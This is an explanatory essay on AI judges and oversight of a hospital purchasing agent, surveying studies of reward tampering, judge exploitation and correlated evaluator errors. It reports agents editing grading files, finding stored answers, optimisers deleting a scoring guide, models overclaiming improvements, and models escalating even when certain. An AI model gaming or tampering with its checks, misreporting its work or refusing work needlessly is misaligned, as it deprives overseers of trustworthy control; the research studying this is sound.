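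Models do not follow this rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The accuracy at which a model was as likely to act as to escalate ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent, so some would usually escalate even if certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

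Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. When it could also reason at length, the share rose to 78.8 per cent. Training it on worked calculations gave nearly perfect results when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without one, the trained model made up its own figure, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. A judge ruling on a glove order would have no such figure unless the hospital had measured one.

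The rule also assumes that the person who gets the case is always right. For cases where the only step left is to decide, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 in the formula with the probability that the senior decision-maker is right. If that probability is 95 per cent, the judge's threshold for escalating falls from 90 per cent to 85. A high review cost lowers the threshold much further. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, puts the cost of a human review at about 64 per cent of the cost of an error. At that ratio, and with a reviewer who is always right, escalating is worthwhile only when the model has less than a 36 per cent chance of being right.

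Escalation also fails if the senior party just repeats what it hears. *LAAF* warns that overloaded reviewers approve fluent work without examining it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models in senior roles check the material their subordinates supply. They ran eight models through 12,392 simulated cases based on courts, academic peer review and parliamentary inquiries.

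The court cases came from the US Supreme Court. One lawyer's argument contained a false statement about the case's history, usually about what the lower court had decided, while the judge's file had the correct version. The models repeated the error as fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 per cent. They may have checked the file or remembered the real cases. Usually they avoided the error without pointing it out. They openly corrected it in 9 per cent of rulings with basic instructions, and in 25 per cent when the instructions listed a judge's duties.

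The models did much worse when they had to weigh opinions. In the peer-review test, one call to a model acted as the area chair, who recommends whether a conference should accept a paper, and another call to the same model acted as the program chair, who decides. Both could read the whole paper. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision, and one detailed review argued for it. With basic instructions, the program chair sided with the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 20 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 per cent for GLM-5.3.

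Only part of that was deference, since the real decision was not necessarily right. Models that read only the paper disagreed with the decision 31 per cent of the time, so the vague reviews added about 17 percentage points. Removing the reviewers' scores hardly changed the result, so hiding the vote count would not solve the problem.

A second tier added little protection. With basic instructions, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of the 944 cases with a vague majority. Telling the program chair to decide independently, and to overrule a recommendation that only counted votes, reduced the share of decisions that followed the vague majority to 28 per cent. It also reduced the share that followed a detailed majority supporting the real decision, from 99 to 91 per cent.

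In the parliamentary test, 39 per cent of the time, models reported a witness's claim but left out both limits the witness had placed on it. That figure is less certain, because the people who checked the scoring disagreed widely about what counted as leaving out a limit.

Unlike a manager, the senior models in Xie and colleagues' study could not question their subordinates. Still, the results suggest that a senior model is better at rejecting a false claim that the file contradicts than at deciding whose argument is stronger. If the hospital uses one for referred glove orders, it should give the model the strike notice and the delivery records as well as the three reviewers' opinions.

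### Appeal

When the judge blocks an agent's order, the agent may be able to change the order and resubmit it. To do that, it has to know what would make the order acceptable. Suppose the judge blocked an order because it was over budget and the supplier was unapproved. If the judge gives only "over budget" as the reason, the explanation is true, but a cheaper order from the same supplier would be blocked again.

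*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three models to rate explanations of requests that a system had denied for several reasons. They rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations as correct or nearly so, but the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would get the request approved. Two of the models did much better when asked directly whether the suggested change would work, but the third did not. If a program can check the rule, the hospital can avoid the problem by running the changed order through that program before telling the agent what to fix.

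An appeal can also challenge the ruling itself. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) used 27 appeals on an e-commerce site as test cases. The reviewers overturned 19 of the original decisions, taking an average of 4.89 investigative steps in those cases and 2.00 in the rest. People mostly appeal when they expect to win, so the 70 per cent reversal rate can't be taken as the error rate for all the site's decisions. The step counts suggest that a successful appeal takes more work than rereading the file, and the reviewer in L3M had no tools for that work.

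Appeals correct only the errors that someone has a reason to raise. An agent that can appeal will contest the 10 good orders that the judge in the earlier example condemned, but it has no reason to contest the 20 mistakes that the judge missed. If nobody else can appeal, the process will make the judge more lenient without making it better at finding mistakes. The hospital should therefore be able to appeal too, for example when it finds a warning on the mail server that the record left out.

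Appeals matter most for verdicts the agent learns from. Wrongly blocking an order costs 200 dollars once, but wrongly teaching the agent to avoid supplier A when the supplier's risk of delay is 5 per cent costs 500 dollars an order, or 5,000 dollars a week at ten orders a week, until someone notices. The hospital could let the agent learn from a verdict only after the time for an appeal has passed. It can usually wait, because the order has already gone out and the agent can learn from it next week. It could also require stronger evidence to teach the agent something than to warn about a single order.

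## The learner: what happens when verdicts train the agent

A judge that errs on a few orders is still useful to a hospital that only reads its verdicts. But once the verdicts train the agent, those few errors can affect every order.

Suppose the judge catches 98 per cent of the agent's bad orders, but approves any order whose stated reason mentions a surgeon's request. At first, only 2 per cent of the bad orders mention one, and those are the ones the judge misses. But orders that mention a surgeon's request get better verdicts, so training on those verdicts makes such mentions more common. If every order ends up including one, the judge misses every bad order. The judge still applies the same standard, but the 98 per cent catch rate that the hospital measured before training no longer holds.

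### Progress that is only luck

Random errors can also make useless changes look like improvements, although they favour no particular behaviour. Suppose the hospital tries ten changes to the agent's instructions and none has any effect. The judge scores the agent under each version, with a random, bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of one point. A single useless change has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to gain more than a point. With ten, the chance that at least one does so is 82 per cent, and the best appears to gain about 1.5 points on average. With a hundred, the best appears to gain about 2.5 points on average.

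This noise can hide real improvements. If one of the hundred changes truly gained a point and the other 99 did nothing, that one would get the top score only about 8 per cent of the time.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose a procedure scores the original agent and then 99 changed versions that are no better, and adopts each version that beats the best score so far. On average, it adopts about four useless changes and reports a gain of 2.5 standard deviations. The false gain grows with the number of versions scored, regardless of the number of rounds. The proof assumes independent scoring errors. If the judge scores every version on the same old orders, the errors partly coincide and the false gain is smaller.

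The remedy is to score the winner again on orders that were not used to choose it. A useless change then has an expected gain of zero. The hospital can also repeat the process with the verdicts shuffled, which shows how much apparent progress comes from selection alone. Fresh orders do not remove a judge's consistent error, though. The same judge would acquit the new orders that mention a surgeon, and so would a second judge with the same weakness.

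Many researchers skip these checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of AI systems that their developers described as recursively self-improving. By their count, 60 per cent reported testing on tasks that had not influenced any selection, and 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete reruns. An AI assistant did much of the work of classifying the studies. In a random sample that a person classified independently and a third reader checked, the shares were lower, at 45 and 14 per cent.

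### Training an agent to convince its judge

Optimising against a learned judge can backfire. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied reward models, scoring models that learn to predict people's preferences. Wahi summarises their finding as a score that rises while true quality falls. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that later work documented the problem further and found that combining several reward models reduces it but does not eliminate it. Other researchers have found that training on people's ratings can also teach a model to mislead the raters.

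Zhou's experiment used grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each problem and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. A separate program compared the final answers with the answer key, but the model never received the results, either when writing answers or when judging them.

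Averaged over three runs on 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In one run, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65 to 91 per cent.

The judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, inflated the pass rate. When Zhou rewarded answers using the answer key instead, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the new wrong answers, so the judge had not simply become more lenient during training. These wrong answers were shorter than the earlier ones and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

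The room for this kind of error depends on how often the agent is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share that are right × share of right answers rejected)

The difference therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, which was 0.80 in this experiment. When Zhou let the models reason first, accuracy started at 0.76 to 0.88 and the difference after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. If a purchasing agent gets 5 per cent of its orders wrong, the verdicts can overstate the share of good orders by at most 5 points, though the wrong orders could be the expensive ones.

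Training on an imperfect judge can work. Kenton and colleagues' model ended up better at mathematics than its judge. But results can vary between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with another model, Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs, so a hospital can't assume that one successful training run means the next will be safe.

The problem can also appear without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding task and kept one that the judge approved. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 percentage points with a single program to 59 with this method. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

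*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and degrades elsewhere. Zhou's problems had answers that a program could check, but the judge assessed how plausible an answer was instead of solving the problem itself.

Making the judge answer each problem itself before using the model's answer largely stopped it from accepting wrong answers. On a subset of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the result, but only 1.2 per cent when it first had to write down its own answer, with the model's answer still visible. Zhou also trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.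 Its verdicts prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

For the glove order, the judge should estimate supplier A's risk of delay from the delivery records before it reads the agent's forecast. This works only if the judge can make a good estimate. In Zhou's coding test, the smallest judge did worse when it committed to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, such as a percentage, and many disputes about a decision don't have such an answer.

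### A field report on PROCTOR

PROCTOR is the system, described earlier, in which an AI reviewer approved six changes that made results worse. Wahi's field report on it covers ten evaluation suites (sets of test cases), nine on contracts and other legal documents and one on code quality. One model diagnoses an agent's failures, another drafts a change to the agent's instructions, and the reviewer approves or rejects the draft. None of the three has tools. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the approved changes.

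Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, but the report lists twelve. They come from biases in the judge, faults in the scoring software, wrong labels in the test data, and optimisers that exploit the scoring. Several occurred in early prototypes that lacked PROCTOR's safeguards.

In one prototype, an optimiser meant to improve an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. The reference ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the version without a scoring guide as the best.

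A tribunal could make the same mistake if its software counted a missing delivery date as "on time". The learner would then favour actions that left delivery dates out of the record. The software should instead stop and report the missing date.

Wrong labels did more damage when an optimiser learned from them. A fault in importing people's decisions labelled some contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly objected, the judge counted the objection as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another suite, the optimiser made the agent fill its explanations with words that earned higher scores from the judge. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Elsewhere, agents found stored answers in their working files and passed all 47 cases in a suite.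 Without access to those files, agents with the same instructions passed 68.1 per cent.

PROCTOR accepts a change under this rule:

- Apply it only if the mechanical checks pass and the judge approves.
- Keep it only if the pass rate measured afterwards is at least as high as before.

The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and added examples, look for instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. It decides questions a program can't settle, such as whether a new rule is general or merely copies the answer to one test case.

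The 13 rejections and reversals mentioned earlier came from about fifty rounds and had these causes:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a deliberately impossible case, a sign that it had seen the answers | 1 |

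Not all 13 rejections prevented disasters. Two were for too many examples, and arose because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The report also counts the deleted scoring guide among the automatic rejections, but says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

The rule has gaps. Removing the tax rules raised the measured pass rate, so that change would have met the condition. A useless change also meets the condition at least half the time if both measurements are equally noisy. The comparison also assumes the judge stays the same between measurements. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, got opposite results a month apart from what was nominally the same commercial judge, though with small samples and access through an intermediary.

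Wahi acknowledges other failures that PROCTOR does not prevent. The mechanical checks catch only the forms of a problem that someone anticipated. After a rejection, the optimiser can revise its draft up to three times with the earlier objections in memory, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may satisfy the reviewer without being any better. A tribunal that explains its verdicts so that the agent can appeal runs the same risk if the explanations also train the agent.

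The best evidence that PROCTOR produces real improvement comes from its largest suite, which has 100 cases. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on the 19 cases it did not use. Most of the other suites had fewer than 20 cases. The account is one author's report on private systems that used a single family of models, and the pass rates come from single runs. It is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it can't show how common they are or how much each safeguard helps.

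### When the agent can reach the judge

Zhou's model exploited the judge's errors without interfering with the judge. An agent might also change the judge or its evidence, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call reward tampering. They use causal diagrams to work out when an agent could have an incentive to do this. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing can affect another. For the glove order, the intended diagram is:

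agent's order → delivery → record → verdict → agent's score

In this theory, an agent has an incentive to bring something about if it is able to do so and its score would rise as a result. That is possible only for things on a path of arrows from the agent's choices to its score. Here the delivery is on such a path, as the hospital wants. Two further paths would cause trouble:

agent → record → verdict → agent's score

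agent → judge's instructions → verdict → agent's score

The agent could raise its score by changing what the judge sees (the upper path) or how the judge rules (the lower path). The lower path includes influencing any feedback that trains the judge. Wahi's prototype had a path like the lower one, because the optimiser could rewrite the judge's instructions and its success depended on the resulting ratings.

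The hospital can remove these paths by denying the agent and the learner write access to the record and the judge. If no path remains, the agent has no incentive to tamper, however capable it becomes, provided the diagram includes every possible influence. If the agent can send messages to the clerk who maintains the judge, for example, the diagram has to include the clerk. A remaining path means that the agent might have an incentive to tamper, but doesn't prove that it does, because an arrow represents only a possible influence.

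Some influences on the verdict are harmless. If the agent calls supplier A to ask about strikes, the call can affect the verdict only through the order the agent then places. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent's only incentive in such a case is to make the answer more informative, which the hospital would want.

Cutting these paths would not have solved Zhou's problem, because that model changed only its own answers, and any judge has to look at the answers it rates. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat exploiting a flawed judge as a separate problem from tampering.

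### Rating one order while placing another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can influence every source of feedback. Their method, decoupled approval, breaks the link between an action that distorts the ratings and the rating the agent learns from.

Suppose the agent can either place a sound order or tamper with the judge, and tampering adds 10 points to the judge's next rating. An untampered judge would give the sound order 1 point and tampering 0. In ordinary training, the judge rates each action after the agent has taken it, so the sound order gets 1 point, tampering gets 10, and the agent learns to tamper.

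With decoupled approval, the agent makes two independent random choices from its current behaviour. It carries out one and submits the other to the judge, and the learner adjusts the agent according to the rating of the submitted choice. Suppose the agent picks each option half the time. It then tampers in half of the rounds, whichever option it submits, and this adds an average of 5 points to either rating. A submitted sound order averages 1 + 5 = 6 points, and submitted tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. The sound order keeps its true one-point lead, so the agent learns to prefer it.

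Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be with undistorted ratings. The reason is that the update depends only on differences between options:

average rating of an option = true rating + average distortion

Because the agent draws the two choices independently, the average distortion is the same for every option and cancels out. The judge does not have to recognise tampering. In experiments in a simulated 3D environment, agents trained with standard methods learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval did not and still performed their tasks well.

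The proof assumes that tampering raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount. If the agent persuades the judge that supplier A is never late, only the ratings of orders from A go up, so the error doesn't cancel out. The persuasive wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also break the assumption, because the judge's error depended on the answer it was rating. If tampering replaces the feedback with a constant, no method can learn from it.

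The team also adapted the method to Q-learning, a learning algorithm that estimates the value of each option separately. There they had to divide each update by the probability of submitting that option, because otherwise the agent could still learn to tamper. A judge needs the same correction when estimating regret from past orders.

In a tribunal, the judge would rate orders that the agent proposed but did not place, so the judge could never see how they turned out. This suits verdicts made in foresight, but it requires the judge to predict an order's consequences well, which the proof assumes it can do.

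### Keeping the test cases private

An agent that can't alter its judge may still learn too much about it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in program evolution, where a language model writes many versions of a program and an evaluator scores them so the search can build on the best. Their system, EvoTrias, uses separate components to direct the search, write the programs and judge them.

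The judging component is called Protected Judgment. The task's objective, limits and scoring measures are public, but the evaluator's code and test cases are private. The evaluator takes in a program and returns only its validity, its score and some summary measures. The instructions forbid agents to read the evaluator, and software blocks any attempt. Where the task allows, the evaluator also runs as a separate service.

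To test the benefit, Ai and colleagues ran three systems with the evaluator exposed and with it protected, three times each. Each system had to write a program that filters noise from signals. They scored the programs on the original cases, new cases of the same kinds, and signals and noise of new kinds. The table gives the score with the evaluator exposed minus the score with it protected.

| System | Original cases | New cases, same kinds | New kinds |
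|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |

Exposure raised the score by an average of 0.093 on the original cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of cases, so much of the apparent gain came from fitting the original cases. One system kept an advantage of 0.066, perhaps because reading the evaluator helped it understand the task. The other two systems' small losses may be due to chance, since there was one main task and only three runs per setting. On a second task, packing circles into a square, exposure changed the score by less than 1 per cent. That task has only one fixed arrangement to solve, so it had no unseen cases on which the score could fall.

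A hospital could follow the same division. The agent should know the cost of a late delivery and the method for estimating risk, because both help it buy well. It should not know which old orders the hospital will use to test the next version. Even private cases become less reliable as tests with repeated use, because each score reveals a little about them and a learner that tries hundreds of versions can exploit that. The hospital should therefore keep some orders for a final check and replace them after use.

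### Learning without gaining new permissions

The last safeguard limits what an agent can do after it has learned something wrong. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) suggest letting learning change which actions an agent proposes but never which actions it may carry out. The operator writes a document stating the agent's task, the effects it must not cause and the limit of its authority. A hash of this document identifies the agent, and anyone can recompute the hash at start-up. The agent's weights, memory and skills can change freely, but the document can become more permissive only with the operator's signature.

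A gate checks what every proposed action would do, whatever the agent calls it. An edit labelled "routine update" still counts as tampering if it changes the test that scores the agent. The gate also checks combinations of actions, because reading a secret and sending a message may each be acceptable while sending the secret is not.

Qin and colleagues prove a limit on the risk over a whole run:

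chance of an action beyond the agent's authority ≤ chance that the gate misjudges an effect + chance that something bypasses the gate + chance that someone forges the hash or signature

The agent's lessons are not part of this sum. A badly mistaken lesson can make the agent useless but can't give it more authority, as long as learning never changes the gate or the document.

The guarantee depends on how well the gate recognises effects, and the proof does not give a reliable way to do this for every possible action. In a test of 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden effect, a gate that relied on names and stated intentions let 75 per cent through. The strongest version, which also traced what each action did as it ran, let none through. Even if those attempts were a random sample, zero out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. A learner that scored better with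 disguised actions would search for cases the gate misses, just as it searches for a judge's mistakes.

The team also tested the gate on two small language models that were repairing software and were repeatedly told that their work was still failing. Without the gate, one model tried to alter the files used to grade it in 27 per cent of runs, and the other did so in 31 per cent. On its worst kind of task, each model tried this in all 12 runs. None of these attempts produced a passing result. With the gate, no forbidden action took effect, as its design implies. On one kind of task, one model found the proper repair in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 without it. On the worst tasks, neither model found the repair with or without the gate.

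Another of their experiments tested what agents learn from refusals. A model summarised past refusals of its proposals as a general rule, then used the rule on new tasks. The share of forbidden proposals fell in all three models tested, from 34 to 0 per cent in one and from 43 to 26 per cent in another. With only seven new tasks per model, these differences were not statistically significant. Mixing up the reasons for the refusals worked as well in one model and better in the other two. The models seem to have learned to avoid a broad type of action without learning why a particular action was wrong. A purchasing agent that learned this way might avoid supplier A altogether after a few verdicts about strike notices.

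The gate could stop the purchasing agent from editing delivery records or raising its own spending limit. It would not correct an agent that had learned from bad verdicts to buy from A at the wrong times, because each of those purchases would be within the agent's authority.

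## Whether a second evaluator is independent of the agent

To correct an agent that has learned to buy from supplier A at the wrong times, a judge has to recognise those orders as mistakes. For that, its errors should be independent, meaning it doesn't tend to go wrong on the same orders as the agent. Its evidence should also be independent, meaning it doesn't rely on the agent for its facts.

Running the judge as a separate process does not guarantee that it is independent of the agent. A second copy of the agent's model on its own server will probably repeat the agent's mistakes, and if it reads only the agent's file, it has only the agent's facts. A model from another company can have the same problems. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* that many models learn from overlapping collections of text,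 and that developers often train one model on another's output.

A judge can have one kind of independence without the other. Suppose the agent opened a strike notice, decided that it didn't matter and left it out of the file.

| | Judge reads only the agent's file | Judge also searches the mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent's mistakes | Never learns of the notice | Finds the notice, then dismisses it as the agent did |
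| Makes different mistakes | Never learns of the notice, but may question the agent's estimate of the risk | Finds the notice and may see that it mattered |

### What shared errors cost

Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 orders are mistakes. A judge that misses 20 per cent of them lets 20 through, while one that shares the agent's blind spots and misses 70 per cent lets 70 through.

A judge that shares an agent's blind spot can miss far more of the agent's mistakes than a general test suggests. Suppose a hospital's judge misses 10 per cent of ordinary mistakes but 90 per cent of those that come from a shared blind spot, such as ignoring strike notices. If the hospital tests the judge on a general collection of bad orders, and one in eight comes from that blind spot, the judge misses 20 per cent. But the agent already avoids the mistakes it can recognise, so three in four of its own might come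 from the blind spot. The judge would then miss 70 per cent of the agent's mistakes. The hospital should therefore test the judge on mistakes this agent has made.

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. If three judges each miss 20 per cent of mistakes independently, their majority vote misses 10.4 per cent, while three that all miss the same mistakes still miss 20 per cent. A vote can also make things worse. If three judges each miss 70 per cent of mistakes because they share the agent's blind spots, but their errors are otherwise independent, the majority misses 78.4 per cent.

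### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, a pair chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent at random.

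Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even when the models came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

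They also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This gave weaker models too much credit, because wrong answers counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake, and stronger models too little, because they lost marks for right answers wherever the key was wrong. A judge weaker than the purchasing agent could likewise mark good orders as bad because it doesn't understand them.

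Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If they are unrelated, both are right 64 per cent of the time and they choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree 80 per cent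 of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42, on a scale where unrelated models score zero.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The link remained after controlling for the marked models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, with 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41 per cent.

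Similarity between the evaluator and the agent also matters when the evaluator's verdicts are used to train the agent. Across 12 pairs in which a weak model labelled the training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. If this continues, more capable judges will be more likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. But the results are correlations, and the similarity measure works only on multiple-choice questions. Proving that similarity causes judges to favour a model would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and there is no established way to do that.

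### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Two models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose an agent and a judge each rule on 900 easy orders, where each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 100 hard ones, where each is wrong half the time. Each is then wrong on 95 orders, or 9.5 per cent. If those errors were spread evenly, the two would fail together on about 9 orders. Instead they fail together on about 27, even if they share no blind spot, because more than half of each model's errors fall on the hard orders.

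The hospital loses the same money whether the agent and the judge share a blind spot or the order is hard, but the remedy differs. A judge with different blind spots can help in the first case, while hard orders call for a more capable judge or more evidence.

Kuai and colleagues designed a statistical test that separates the two causes. For each pair of models, it estimates a question's difficulty from how many other models get it wrong, and then calculates:

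dependence = average over all questions of easiness × (joint failure − p × q)

Joint failure is 1 if both models got the question wrong and 0 otherwise. The terms p and q are the two models' chances of failing a question of that difficulty, and easiness is the share of other models that got it right. Multiplying by easiness gives more weight to failures on easy questions, which are better evidence of a shared blind spot. To check whether a result could be due to chance, a program simulates many sets of answers from independent models and counts how often they produce a value at least as high. A second measure tests whether two models that both fail choose the same wrong answer more often than that answer's general popularity predicts.

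Among 18 models from six families, the tests found dependence within families and between recent models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more a judge depended on the model it was judging, the more often its approvals of that model's answers were wrong, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and about 0.45 on mathematics problems. The mathematics result is fragile, because the first measure's correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.03 when easiness was given no weight.

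Adjusting for the dependence did little to improve the verdicts. A majority vote of three judges was right 84.7 per cent of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1 per cent, and also giving dependent judges less weight raised it to 88.2 per cent. A hospital would get more from using the test to choose a judge than to reweight the judges it already has.

The strongest recent models share many of their errors. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Using models from different companies made little difference. Pairs of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42,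 compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

A formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For these three models the result is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Some of those errors may not be real mistakes, because the judges had to say how two sentences relate, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

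Models may also share a standard of good behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models described themselves in questionnaires, then 151 people and three judge models rated their answers to ordinary requests. No judge model rated a model from its own company. On responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

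If that holds, a judge model that confirms an agent's favorable assessment of itself adds little evidence that people would agree. But the difference appeared on only one of five traits, and its p-value of 0.04 is not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, not established.

### When the facts come from the agent

Even an evaluator with its own way of reasoning can fail if all its facts come from the agent. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this in a preliminary pilot by keeping the agent the same and changing how its work was evaluated, mainly what the evaluator could see.

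The agent edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: whether the page clearly invited visitors to sign up, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The simulated visitors stayed the same throughout a run, so any change in sign-ups came from the edit. Before each run, Park and Choi checked that the agent could not reach the simulator.

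In each round the agent proposed an edit. If the evaluator accepted it, the edit went live, and if not, the system undid it and told the agent why. They compared three evaluators:

- **Self-report** accepted every edit that the agent said was an improvement.
- **The strong judge** was a more capable model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the number of sign-ups. Its instructions were to reject by default, and warned that decorative edits could drive visitors away.
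- **The outside check** was a program that accepted an edit only if sign-ups in the simulator rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six rounds, which makes 54 rounds in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every one, but 56 per cent of the edits brought none. Sign-ups started at about 33 and ended as follows:

| Evaluator | Accepted edits that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
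|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 77 |
| Strong judge | 44% | 38% | 87 |
| Outside check | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The outside check's zeros are true by definition, because it used the same count that defined an improvement. The strong judge's results are the informative ones. Every useless edit it accepted reduced sign-ups. Its percentages rest on few cases, about 4 of 9 accepted edits and 3 of 8 real improvements.

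In one self-report run, the agent's first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial. It described each as an improvement, but by the end sign-ups had fallen to 91.

The strong judge's reasons were plausible, but it had no way to predict how these visitors would respond. For example, it approved a redesigned opening section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. It could measure the page's size but not how many visitors a larger page would drive away.

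Two further tests support this explanation. In one, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge then accepted no useless edits and did as well as the outside check. Self-report still accepted useless edits half the time. In the other test, the agent learned from the outside check only whether an edit had been accepted, not how many people had signed up. Sign-ups still reached 110, so most of the benefit came from accepting the right edits rather than from the extra information.

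The pilot used one agent model, one main task and three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi also wrote the simulator's rules, and different rules would change the size of the gap. They had planned to count an accepted edit as a failure only if it left sign-ups exactly unchanged, and later also counted accepted edits that reduced sign-ups. The change is sensible, but under the original definition all three evaluators would have had a failure rate of zero.

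The simulator's count also differed from real value. The judge rejected one improvement, the removal of a step that verified new users, on the grounds that it would only add unverified sign-ups. A real site owner might well agree with the judge.

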